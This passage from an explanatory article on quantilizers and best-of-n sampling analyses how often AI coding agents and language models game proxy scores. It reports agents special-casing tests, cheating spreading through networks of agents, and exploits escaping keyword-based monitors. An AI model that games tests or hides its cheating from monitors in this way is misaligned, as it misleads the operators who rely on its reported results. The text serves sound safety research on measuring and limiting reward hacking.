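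The rate also depends on which behavior the score rewards by mistake. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) asked a small Llama model for stories about an ancient forest, and used scores that secretly rewarded a particular word. Before training, "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of the stories, "forgotten" in 7.8% and "whisper" in 84%. These words are harmless, but a harmful habit could be just as common in a model's ordinary output, and the designers won't know in advance which habits their score mistakenly rewards.

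| Behaviour | Exploit rate | Smallest q for a 5% limit | Smallest q for a 25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lying about a coin toss | 13.3% | none | 0.53 |
| People cheating to get the shorter task | 18.3% | none | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3, standard tasks | 0.6% | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek-V3, harder tasks | 3.9% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Rule-trained model, ImpossibleBench coding | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Same model, School of Reward Hacks | 23% | none | 0.92 |
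| Llama using "Tuesday" | 0.16% | 0.032 | 0.0064 |
| Llama using "whisper" | 84% | none | none |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (after reinforcement learning) | 13.9% | none | 0.56 |

Developers had already taught all of these models to follow instructions, and "before reinforcement learning" mostly means before the training that the researchers were studying. The table therefore gives only a rough idea of what a purely pretrained model would do.

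An exploit that is rare at first can become common with further training. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning on the flawed score, "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of the stories, about 300 times as often as before. A 0.1-quantilizer could have raised the original rate to at most 1.6%.

### The same model in different company

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of how context changes the rate, with 17 experiments and about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem from ImpossibleBench in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade special-casing and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

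When the instructions included an added sentence mentioning that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated in a comparison group that could open a shared record, which was still empty. Among agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

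Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The experiments with the shared record are better evidence of causation because Vaid controlled exactly what each agent saw in them.

Since honest programs fail the faulty test, cheating programs rank above nearly all honest ones, and the share of exploits in the quantilizer's output is close to its upper limit of ε/q. Suppose an operator measured the 2% rate and chose q = 0.4 to keep that share at 5%. Once a neighbour had cheated, ε would rise to 44% even though the model and task were the same. Because this exceeds q, the quantilizer would cheat every time.

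As in the safety monitoring example, the quantilizer's own choices could cause such a jump in ε, for instance if the coding system saves its submissions where later attempts can see them. Rejecting the exploits may not be enough to prevent this. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, holding cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

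These models had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so their exploit rates can't be used to estimate a pretrained model's rate. The rates also vary a lot even among finished products. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that the test accepted. But evaluating lone agents on fresh tasks can clearly miss exploits that appear later.

The exploit rate also depends on how difficult the task is. When Thaman made the honest solutions harder to reach and left the shortcuts as they were, DeepSeek-V3's exploit rate rose from 0.6% to 3.9%. Two Claude models that had never used an exploit on the standard tasks did so in 1.2% and 1.8% of runs on the harder ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) lets agents play several games in a row with full memory of the earlier ones, and counts exploits over the whole series, because exploits often appear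 only after an agent has gained some experience.

### How many clean samples are enough?

If the exploit rate is ε, the probability that n independent draws contain no exploits is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about e^(−εn). This falls to 5% when εn is about 3, so finding no exploits in n draws gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the exploit rate. For example, 300 attempts with no exploits rule out a rate above about 1% at 95% confidence.

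To certify an exploit share below 5% at q = 0.01, the operator needs ε to be below 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. That takes about 6,000 clean samples. In general the number is 3/(δq) for a tolerated exploit share of δ:

| q | Clean samples for δ = 5% | Clean samples for δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.001 | 60,000 | 300,000 |

A single exploit in the sample raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the operator would need about 9,500 samples instead of 6,000. Even if the true exploit rate is 1 in 10,000, five times lower than required, a sample of 6,000 has a 45% chance of containing at least one exploit.

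Small counts also make published rates less precise than they look. Prime Intellect's percentages match counts of 1, 50 and 535 out of 640 stories. If the sample was 640 stories, the rate for "Tuesday" comes from one story, and the true rate could be as high as 0.7%.

Long tasks are expensive to run. Thaman's runs cost between $5 and $50 each with the leading commercial models, so 6,000 of them would cost between $30,000 and $300,000, not including the cost of checking them for exploits.

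The operator could reduce the checking by ranking the 6,000 attempts and inspecting only the 60 with the highest scores, which are the ones a 0.01-quantilizer would choose from. If all 60 are clean, the 3/n rule directly gives a limit of 5% on the exploit share. Unlike a limit on ε, this result holds only for the score used in the test, so the developers have to check again if they change the score.

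It also matters whether the samples come from one task or many. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) drew 1,024 attempts at each of 992 programming problems before starting reinforcement learning, about a million in all, which is enough to measure a very low average rate. For any single problem, however, 1,024 attempts without an exploit would show only that the rate is below 0.3%, so guaranteeing at most a 5% chance of an exploit would require a q of at least 0.06.

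The same average exploit rate can have different consequences depending on how exploits are spread across tasks. If ε is 1% on every task, a 0.1-quantilizer may use an exploit up to 10% of the time on each. If instead every attempt at one task in a hundred is an exploit, and the other tasks have none, the quantilizer uses an exploit on exactly 1% of tasks. Both cases are within the overall limit of 10%, but in the second, changing q makes no difference because even a random attempt at the bad task is an exploit.

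### Estimating rates too low to count

Researchers have looked for ways to avoid drawing thousands of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing how much a single answer can miss. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the model was sampled 10,000 times on each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

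Their faster method is importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that harmful answers become common, then sample from the altered model. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt may be far off for another.

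The method has done much worse on coding exploits. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt to track exploits in a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model during fine-tuning. The coding problems contained hints on how to cheat. At the first checkpoint, direct counting found two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, while importance sampling put the rate at 3 in a billion. To keep the exploit share to at most 5%, an operator who relied on the importance sampling estimate would think q could be as low as 0.00000006, but based on the direct count, q must be at least about 0.004.

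The error arose because the researchers sampled reasoning in which the model planned to cheat, but most of the early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code. Importance sampling is reliable only if the altered model produces the exploits that the original is most likely to use. The trend in the estimates did predict which kinds of exploit would later become common, but the test was an easy one that mainly compared models trained on exploits with models that were not.

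Another approach uses a small set of prompts to predict the worst case among many more. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each of several hundred prompts would produce a dangerous answer. They took the ten highest probabilities, fitted a line to how they grew with the number of prompts (after a logarithmic transformation), and extended the line to much larger numbers of prompts. In 86% of their misuse tests, forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value.

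This method could help find the tasks with the highest exploit rates before a quantilizer is deployed, though a tenfold error in the forecast means a tenfold error in q. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the first few hundred, which would not be true of Vaid's agents once their neighbours started to cheat.

### Exploits that nobody counts

All these methods need a way to recognise exploits. If a grader catches only half of them, the true rate is twice the measured one, and certifying an upper limit on the rate takes twice as many clean samples. If the grader always misses one kind of exploit, taking more samples will not reveal that kind.

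Thaman's grader applied fixed rules to the logs of each run. To check it, Thaman read 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no exploits. By the 3/n rule, this only shows that fewer than 6% of unflagged runs contained one. This limit is ten times the rate reported for DeepSeek-V3, so Thaman treats the published rates as lower bounds.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal every exploit. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits in Thaman's tests came with an explicit rationale. In EleutherAI's experiment, the reasoning for 35 of the 56 exploits at an early checkpoint contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", but at a later checkpoint only a sixth of exploits lacked such words. So a monitor that looks for these words may work worst on models that rarely cheat, which are the ones an operator would want as a base distribution.

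The definition of an exploit can raise or lower the count. In one of their two settings, Deng and colleagues count a program as a hack only if it passes every example in the prompt and fails every other test. A program that stores the example answers and returns 0 for everything else would not be counted if the correct answer to even one of the other tests were 0. In the other setting, they count failed attempts to rig the tests and even working programs that come with a rigged test, so that definition is broader than the one used for ε here.

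False alarms can also inflate the measured rate, especially when exploits are rare. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of honest programs and the true exploit rate is 0.1%, about ten in eleven flagged programs are honest. In Vaid's first experiment, 22% of the programs flagged by the automatic detector were not cheats, so separate language models checked every flagged program.

The most worrying errors are those the grader shares with the proxy score. Suppose a program corrupts records on the last day of the month, and both the tests and the grader miss it. The program ranks at the top, but the grader finds no exploits in the sample, so the operator picks a small q.

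### Which human distribution?

A language model gives every possible text a definite probability, but the probability that a person would take a given action is less definite, because a person in a particular situation does only one thing.

A very good predictor might assign 99.9% probability to a single action the person could take. A 0.1-quantilizer built on its predictions would take that action at least 99% of the time, so it would barely improve on imitation. At q = 0.001, other actions could fill the whole fraction of the distribution that the quantilizer samples from. But their small probabilities might mostly reflect the predictor's errors, and then the quantilizer would be choosing among those errors instead of actions the person might really have taken.

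The exploit rate can therefore depend on how well the predictor distinguishes between people. Suppose 26.6% of the participants in the coin-toss study always lie when they lose, and the others never do. A predictor that can't tell the two groups apart assigns everyone an exploit rate of 13.3%. One that distinguishes them assigns 50% to the liars and zero to everyone else. At q = 0.1, the bound is vacuous for everyone with the first predictor. With the second, it guarantees complete honesty from everyone except the liars, for whom it is still vacuous. Alternatively, everyone may lie after roughly a quarter of their losses. Coin-toss experiments can't distinguish these cases because, as *How often do you cheat?* explains, they reveal dishonesty only in the total for a group.

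A designer can get a wider distribution by varying the situation slightly and predicting what the person would do in each version. For example, the options could come in a different order, or the person could have just thought of a random word. This makes some sense, since people often fail to choose a plan only because it didn't occur to them. But some variations spoil the decision by changing something it should depend on, such as the temperature of the room when the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket. The choice of variations also affects ε. If some versions put the person under time pressure, shortcuts will probably be more common.

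The designer could instead pool the choices of many people, which gives plenty of variety but also includes the habits of the least scrupulous. If 10 engineers in 1,000 special-case their tests, the pool has an exploit rate of 1%, even if the engineer the operator most wanted to copy would never do it.

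## What have experiments with quantilizers and best-of-n sampling shown?

Researchers have run only a few small experiments on quantilizers themselves. Carey published the main set in 2019, two years after Everitt and colleagues simulated a simpler design. There is much more evidence on best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs and limits amplification in a similar way.

### Carey's three games

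Carey adapted three standard test environments so that the proxy score differed from the true reward. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley between two hills has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy score rewarded it for being far to the right at each moment. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay upright and move forward, and the proxy score was how far it leaned forward on average. In Video Pinball, an Atari game, the proxy score was the game's score. The true reward was that score minus a penalty for time the ball spent between the upper-right bumpers, where a player can keep it bouncing indefinitely by nudging the table.

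This bumper trick is the exploit. The penalty can only lower the true reward, so Video Pinball is the only one of the three games where the quantilizer's guarantee applies. In the other two, the hidden part of the reward can be positive or negative without limit, so Carey's theorems give a guarantee only for exact imitation.

Carey ranked recordings of people playing each game by proxy score and trained a neural network to copy the top fraction q, for several values of q between 0.5 and 0.01. The baselines were an imitator that copied all the recordings and a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy score.

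| Game | Human demonstrations | Quantilizers' true reward compared with the optimizer | Compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Higher | Somewhat lower |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Higher | Much higher at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Higher | Somewhat lower |

The reinforcement-learning agents all gamed the proxy score. One kept its car on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, one leaned forward until it fell over, and one trapped the ball between the bumpers. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in every game. But plain imitation did better still in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, so the quantilizers' advantage there came from copying people, and selecting by score reduced that advantage. Carey's abstract describes quantilization as outperforming the baselines on these tasks, but in the detailed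 results it outperformed imitation only in Hopper at q = 0.01.

Hopper suited the method because forward lean correlated with good performance among the human players. The top 1% of recordings by lean (about 38) were therefore good examples to copy. The score failed only when the reinforcement-learning agent raised it far beyond what was useful for walking.

The theoretical bound has little to do with this success, because Hopper's hidden reward is unlimited and the robot could take actions outside the base distribution, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Players used keys to push each joint fully one way, fully the other way, or not at all. Carey's network predicted how likely each option was, and the robot applied the weighted average, so it could push a joint with 40% of full force, which no player could do.

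Video Pinball should have been the best case, but the result was disappointing. The proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell, whereas in the other two games it rose, as it should if the network is learning from better-scoring examples. Because selection failed at its first step, raising the score, the experiment is better evidence about the difficulty of training a quantilizer than about the bound. Lack of data may be part of the reason for the failure, since the top 1% of 380 recordings is about four games.

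Even a perfect quantilizer would not have been guaranteed to beat imitation at pinball. If the human players kept the ball between the bumpers 2% of the time, the bound would allow a 0.1-quantilizer to keep it there up to 20% of the time.

### A grid with one false reward

Everitt and colleagues placed an agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The researchers compared two agents over 100 runs of a million steps each. The quantilizing agent from their theorem picks at random among tiles above a reward threshold. The other agent used Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from experience.

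They tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. All three made the same five tiles eligible, the four goals and the corrupt one, so the agent should pick the corrupt tile one time in five. The ratio ε/q gives the same answer, because the corrupt tile is 4% of the grid and the five eligible tiles are 20%.

| Goal tiles | Predicted chance of the corrupt tile | Predicted true reward | Quantilizer's true reward at the three thresholds | Q-learning's true reward |
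|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.72 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.01 |

The Q-learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizer observed about as much reward but earned far more true reward, especially when there were several goals. Its results varied widely between runs because each run depended mostly on which tile the agent happened to pick.

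The row with one goal tile doesn't fit the prediction. At the highest threshold the quantilizer earned only 0.05, so the simulated agent evidently did not choose evenly between its two options. The general pattern still supports the theory, but the grid's designers set the number of corrupt tiles, which an operator would struggle to know.

### Best-of-n sampling as a practical relative

Best-of-n sampling is easy to run and already common. Suppose the coding system writes n programs and submits the one that passes the most tests. It can submit program a only if at least one of the n attempts is a, which has probability at most n × p(a), where p(a) is the probability of a under the base distribution. Best-of-n sampling therefore makes no program more than n times as likely, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

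The limit on exploits is slightly tighter. The system can submit an exploit only if its sample contains one, so:

exploit share ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

The exploit share equals this limit if every exploit outranks every honest attempt.

| n | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| 32 | 3.2% | 27% | 81% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.4% |
| 512 | 40% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |

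At ε = 1% and n = 10, best-of-n's limit of 9.6% is close to the 10% for a 0.1-quantilizer. At n = 100, its limit is 63%, while a 0.01-quantilizer has no guarantee. They differ because about 37% of batches of 100 contain no exploit, and best-of-n then has to submit an output that isn't one. The 0.01-quantilizer always draws from the top 1% of the whole distribution.

Best-of-n still selects heavily from the top of the ranking. Gui and colleagues note that at n = 64, about half of the selected outputs come from the top 1%. Tests of a scoring model usually average its accuracy over all outputs, so a fault confined to that 1% hardly affects the test result but can determine much of what users receive.

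A 0.1-quantilizer makes no program more than 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, whether it draws 1,000 attempts or 100,000. With best-of-n, each additional sample raises this limit, so using more computing power to improve quality also weakens the safety guarantee.

### Does true reward fall as n grows?

In best-of-n sampling, accuracy often falls when n, the number of answers sampled, becomes large, although the size of the fall and the point where it starts vary a great deal. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports some of the largest falls. The study sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and used a reward model to choose among them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On the harder MATH-500 it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%. On BigBench-Hard,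 a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, so the reward model was by then rejecting nearly every correct answer.

Gui and colleagues found that correctness began to fall at much smaller n in the programming tasks where high-scoring programs were worse than average. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at n = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. With three others, correctness fell from the start. At n = 32, it was lower than for a single random program by 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 17.1 with InternLM2-7B. Nemotron is by far the largest of the four models, so size alone did not prevent the decline.

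In the same paper, however, four reward models chose among up to 256 answers to maths problems, and none showed a statistically clear fall when given both the question and the answer. One of them lost 6 points between n = 4 and n = 256 when given only the answer. Hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format removed most of that loss, so the unusual format may have caused it.

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) offer an explanation for why accuracy can rise and then fall as n increases. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often had a wider spread. The difference in averages matters most when n is small, and the difference in spread matters most when n is large, as with a quantilizer at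 very small q.

If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly:

n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

Here μc and μw are the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, and σc and σw are their standard deviations. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average, n* is about 7 when σw exceeds σc by 0.5, about 260 when it exceeds it by 0.3, and about 270,000 when it exceeds it by 0.2. Accuracy could therefore improve throughout a long trial and still decline at larger n. Gui and colleagues show formally that a fault in the top fraction δ of outputs has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, so they advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest n tested.

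*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) considers prompts that are dangerous because the model seldom produces an acceptable answer. If the number of good candidates stays fixed, adding more samples can only increase the chance that the winner is a bad answer that the score accepts. In the coding example, suppose the model solves a hard task honestly in 0.1% of samples and special-cases the tests in 1%. Then 10 in 11 programs that pass every test are exploits, so with a large n and random tie-breaking, best-of-n selects an exploit about 91% of the time.

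*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the curve of true reward against n either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. This is too strong. Suppose outputs are good in the bottom 37% of the ranking and between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles, and bad everywhere else. Best-of-n then picks a good output 38% of the time at n = 1, 9% at n = 10, 62% at n = 100 and almost never at n = 100,000, so the curve turns twice. Gui and colleagues prove a safer version, in which the curve turns no more often than true value does as rank increases. The curve therefore turns at most once for a score that is reliable up to some point and misleading above it.

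In their main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, written by a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained small proxy reward models on preferences derived from a larger reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. Some proxies produced the rise and fall. Others disagreed with the larger model so badly that any selection gave worse results than sampling from the base model unchanged.

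### Ways to stop before the fall

The simplest remedy is to limit n. Gui and colleagues chose a limit using half the data and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using n = 32, the limit improved correctness by 0.85 points on average across all 65 combinations of task and reward model, and by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations. Choosing the limit this way requires outputs whose correctness the operator can check.

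Yano and colleagues try to avoid the need for such checks. Their method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, assumes that the group with the higher average is correct, and stops sampling when n reaches the estimated crossover. With the reward model most prone to falls in accuracy, the method improved accuracy on the affected datasets and saved computing time. But the assumption would fail for the coding system if special-cased programs scored higher on average than honest ones, because the method would then treat the exploits as correct answers. The researchers list this case among those that need more work.

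Soft best-of-n is a less greedy alternative that draws n outputs and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. Like ordinary best-of-n, it can make an output at most n times as likely as under the base distribution, because the winner is still one of n draws, but an overrated output no longer wins automatically. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a limit on the method's performance and concludes that an intermediate strength of selection is best when the score is flawed. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds this strength using a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. In a test where the proxy was wrong only about the 5% of answers it scored highest, the tuned method achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

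Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unusual answers, a method they call caution. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the base model. When this network predicts poorly on an answer, the reward model probably can't judge that answer reliably, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score.

| Accuracy at n = 512 | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
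|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The last column shows the results of ignoring the reward model and choosing the answer with the smallest penalty. On two of the three benchmarks, this worked better than any method that used the reward model. The second network was trained only on GSM8K, so the benefit carried over to tasks it had not been trained on.

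Caution is likely to be much weaker against common exploits. It identifies bad answers by their rarity, which the second network learns to judge from the base model's output. If several per cent of that output special-cases the tests, the network will learn to predict special-casing too, and the penalty will be small. The method therefore depends on a low exploit rate, as the quantilizer does.

The same is true of a proposal by Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They judge a method by how often its output beats an ordinary output from the base model. By this measure, best-of-n is optimal when n is well chosen but gets worse when n is too large. Their alternative penalizes any probability an output receives above M times its base probability, and they prove that its performance does not decay as n grows. A quantilizer with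 q = 1/M never exceeds that multiple, so it would incur no penalty.

Combining several models can also help, because they are less likely to share errors. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, ranked answers by a weighted combination of the likelihoods that four language models gave them, and used 200 checked problems to set the weights. For answers written by Gemma-3-1B, average accuracy on GSM8K was 43.7% without selection, 59.4% with the best version of best-of-n and 62.8% with the weighted combination. For the strongest of the four models, Phi-3.5-mini, the figures were 81.5%, 84.5% and 84.3%, so the combination did no better than best-of-n.

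### Do these studies measure the exploit rate?

The language-model studies count wrong or low-quality answers, most of which are ordinary mistakes rather than exploits. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which tests the method on models that control robots, comes closer to measuring ε. Without selection, the robots violated safety 10.3% of the time and completed the task safely 43.8% of the time. As n grew, selection increasingly favoured actions with overoptimistic scores. Soft selection among 75 candidates, at suitable strengths, raised safe completion by 8 to 9 percentage points. But a violation is an exploit only if it also scores well, so the 10.3% figure doesn't measure ε either.

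The sample size at which accuracy falls gives some indirect evidence of how common bad outputs are, because they can lower accuracy only when they appear in the sample. With Starling-7B, accuracy fell 16.5 points by n = 32, so misleading programs must appear in at least 16.5% of samples of that size and make up at least 0.56% of the base model's programs. The fall of 7.8 points on GSM8K at n = 512 is much less informative, since outputs as rare as 1 in 6,300 could have caused it. A fall at small n is therefore evidence that bad outputs are common, while a fall at large n may come from rare bad outputs or from common ones that only sometimes score well.

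To test the 1/q bound directly, researchers would label exploits in a large sample from the base model, then measure their share among the selected outputs at several values of q or n. Studies of exploit rates in coding models cover the first step, and best-of-n studies provide methods for the second. The experiments so far support the general prediction that too much selection does harm, but until someone combines the two steps, they won't show how close the share of exploits comes to the limit of ε/q in practice.

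### The cost of common exploits under a divergence penalty

Developers who train a model on a proxy score, instead of selecting among its outputs, often penalize average divergence to keep the model close to the original. In the standard objective that Khalaf and colleagues describe, the model maximizes its average score minus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base distribution. If exploits have a base rate of ε, and training moves all the probability onto them while keeping their relative frequencies the same, each exploit becomes 1/ε times likelier and the divergence is ln(1/ε). At a base rate of 1%, this is 4.6 nats (the 6.6 bits given earlier). A model that exploits half the time diverges by only about 1.6 nats. If the penalty is 0.1 points of score per nat, a complete switch to exploits with a 1% base rate improves the objective once it raises the average score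 by more than 0.46 points, however much damage the exploits do. For a program of 500 tokens, 4.6 nats is less than 0.01 nats per token, so a model that cheats on every task can still look very close to the original by this measure.

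## Is a guarantee relative to ordinary behaviour worth having?

The 1/q bound limits a quantilizer's harm only relative to ordinary behaviour. If, on average, ordinary attempts do $2 of damage, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most $20. If they do $2 million, the limit rises to $20 million. The guarantee's value therefore depends on how harmful ordinary behaviour is, and on whether an action does the same harm when an AI system takes it as when a person does.

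### Living with a multiple of human misconduct

Societies already tolerate a lot of gaming. Salespeople pad their figures and students copy homework, and employers and schools accept some losses while limiting them with audits and exams. A company that loses $10,000 a year this way might accept a 0.5-quantilizer that could lose it $20,000, if the system did much more useful work. People also have a long record of how much harm human misconduct does. To learn the average harm done by an entirely new kind of agent, someone would have to let it act many times, including at its most harmful.

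*The AI, the best human advisor*, an informal proposal related to quantilizers, relies on a similar idea. An AI system shares a sealed box with a simulated human adviser, and the operators want advice that will earn them $10 million within a year. The adviser has three weeks to write a message and perhaps a 0.1% chance of success. The AI must find a message that would succeed and that the adviser had at least a 0.01% chance of writing. A sensible person would almost certainly not write a message that fills the universe with self-replicating machines, so the AI's message shouldn't either.

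One commenter objected that such advice could still cause a market crash or a civil war from which the operators happened to profit, and that the risk grows as the permitted advice becomes more improbable. Suppose one piece of human advice in 1,000 would earn the $10 million, and one in 50 of those would do so by causing a crash. Ordinary advice then causes a crash one time in 50,000, while a 0.001-quantilizer that ranks advice by profit does so one time in 50.

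Another commenter asked why anyone should consider the human adviser safe, since a person with an AI's power might be just as dangerous. The reply made the narrower claim that a person is unlikely to produce a single message that starts a takeover, and cited the three-week limit. So the low risk from human behaviour in this proposal depends on the conditions in which the person works.

The gain in score also has to outweigh the extra harm. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* lists conditions for quantilizing to be useful, among them that a modest improvement on the human demonstrator is enough for the task, and that the score rises steeply enough to justify departing from imitation. A quantilizer has a better guarantee than imitation only if its gain in expected score exceeds k(1/q − 1), where k is the average hidden harm of ordinary behaviour. In the earlier coding example, moving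 from imitation to q = 0.1 raised the expected score by $66. With k = $2 the threshold is $18, so quantilizing has the better guarantee. With k = $8 the threshold is $72, so imitation has the better guarantee, even though the bound multiplies ordinary harm by 10 in both cases.

Ordinary behaviour may also be a poor standard over the long run. LessWrong's entry on mild optimization points out that a quantilizer would probably fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable under the status quo. For example, a laboratory's usual practices might carry a 20% risk of a serious accident each decade, and its staff might adopt an effective safety plan only 1% of the time. A 0.5-quantilizer might raise the risk to 40% and would adopt the plan at most 2% of the time.

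### Would a designer notice the common faults?

Carey argues that a relative guarantee is more attractive if the proxy score already penalizes the mistakes people often make. On this argument, designers ought to know about frequent mistakes, so only rare ones should remain hidden. Carey adds that the demonstrations must properly show any required behaviour that the score leaves out.

Frequent faults are easier to find. If 1% of ordinary programs special-case the tests, someone who reads 300 programs will see about three that do, and can then write extra tests to catch them. The same reader would almost certainly not see a fault that occurs once in a million programs.

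But the argument fits best when the same person writes the score and gives the demonstrations, because a designer is less likely to know the bad habits of people they have never watched. Carey's Mountain Car experiments came close to meeting this condition, since the experimenter played all the recorded games. The Video Pinball recordings, however, came from an existing dataset of other people's games, and a language model learns from text by millions of strangers.

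Commenters on Carey's post disagreed about a related assumption when discussing teachers. The first made a hopeful case for using a pass mark to decide teachers' pay. Another replied that quantilizers address a different problem, in which a school hires at random from the teachers above some threshold. This works best if the group contains a fixed, finite amount of "counterfeit performance". But teachers choose how to teach, and nobody had given a game-theoretic reason to expect them to limit the counterfeiting. The first commenter accepted that the optimistic conclusion depended on the extra assumption that teachers care to some degree about real learning.

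Suppose every teacher drills pupils on past papers, which raises their scores by 10 points but reduces their real learning by 5 points. A school that hires from the top tenth gets a teacher who does 5 points of harm. That is no worse than average and far below the bound of 50, but no value of q would avoid it. If some teachers drill harder than others, hiring from the top tenth also favours the ones who drill hardest.

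This example is also a problem for Carey's argument because schools know that teachers teach to the test. They keep the tests because a better measure would be expensive or doesn't exist. Similarly, the operators of the coding system could know about special-casing but be unable to write tests that catch all of it. A fault that nearly everyone shares may not look like a fault, because reviewers have little honest work to compare it with. Carey's argument is convincing for common faults that are easy to see and penalize, which probably excludes many common exploits.

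### When the actor changes

Even if ordinary behaviour is acceptable in people, the guarantee carries over to an AI system only if each action does the same harm when the system takes it. Write h(a) for the harm action a does when a person takes it, and s(a) for the harm it does when the system takes it. The proof of the 1/q bound then gives:

Σ Q(a)s(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)s(a)

The sum on the right is the average harm the system would do if it took each action as often as people do. The operator has measured Σ p(a)h(a), the average harm that people do. The inequality is still true, and the mistake is to substitute the measured human harm for the sum on the right.

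If no action is more than m times as harmful when the system takes it as when a person does, the limit rises to m/q times the human cost. With a human cost of $2, q = 0.1 and m = 5, the limit is $100 instead of $20. If some action is harmless when a person takes it but harmful when the system does, no value of m is large enough, and the human cost sets no limit.

The effect of greater skill depends on what counts as an action. If an action is the full text of an email, the system can send only emails that a person might have written, so its skill makes little difference to how much harm each one does. If the action is "persuade this customer to renew" and the system works out the details, the base distribution limits how often it tries but not how well it succeeds. A clumsy lie might fool one customer in 20 and a polished one 10 in 20, which makes m = 10. Operators can reduce this problem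 by having the quantilizer choose among finished outputs instead of plans.

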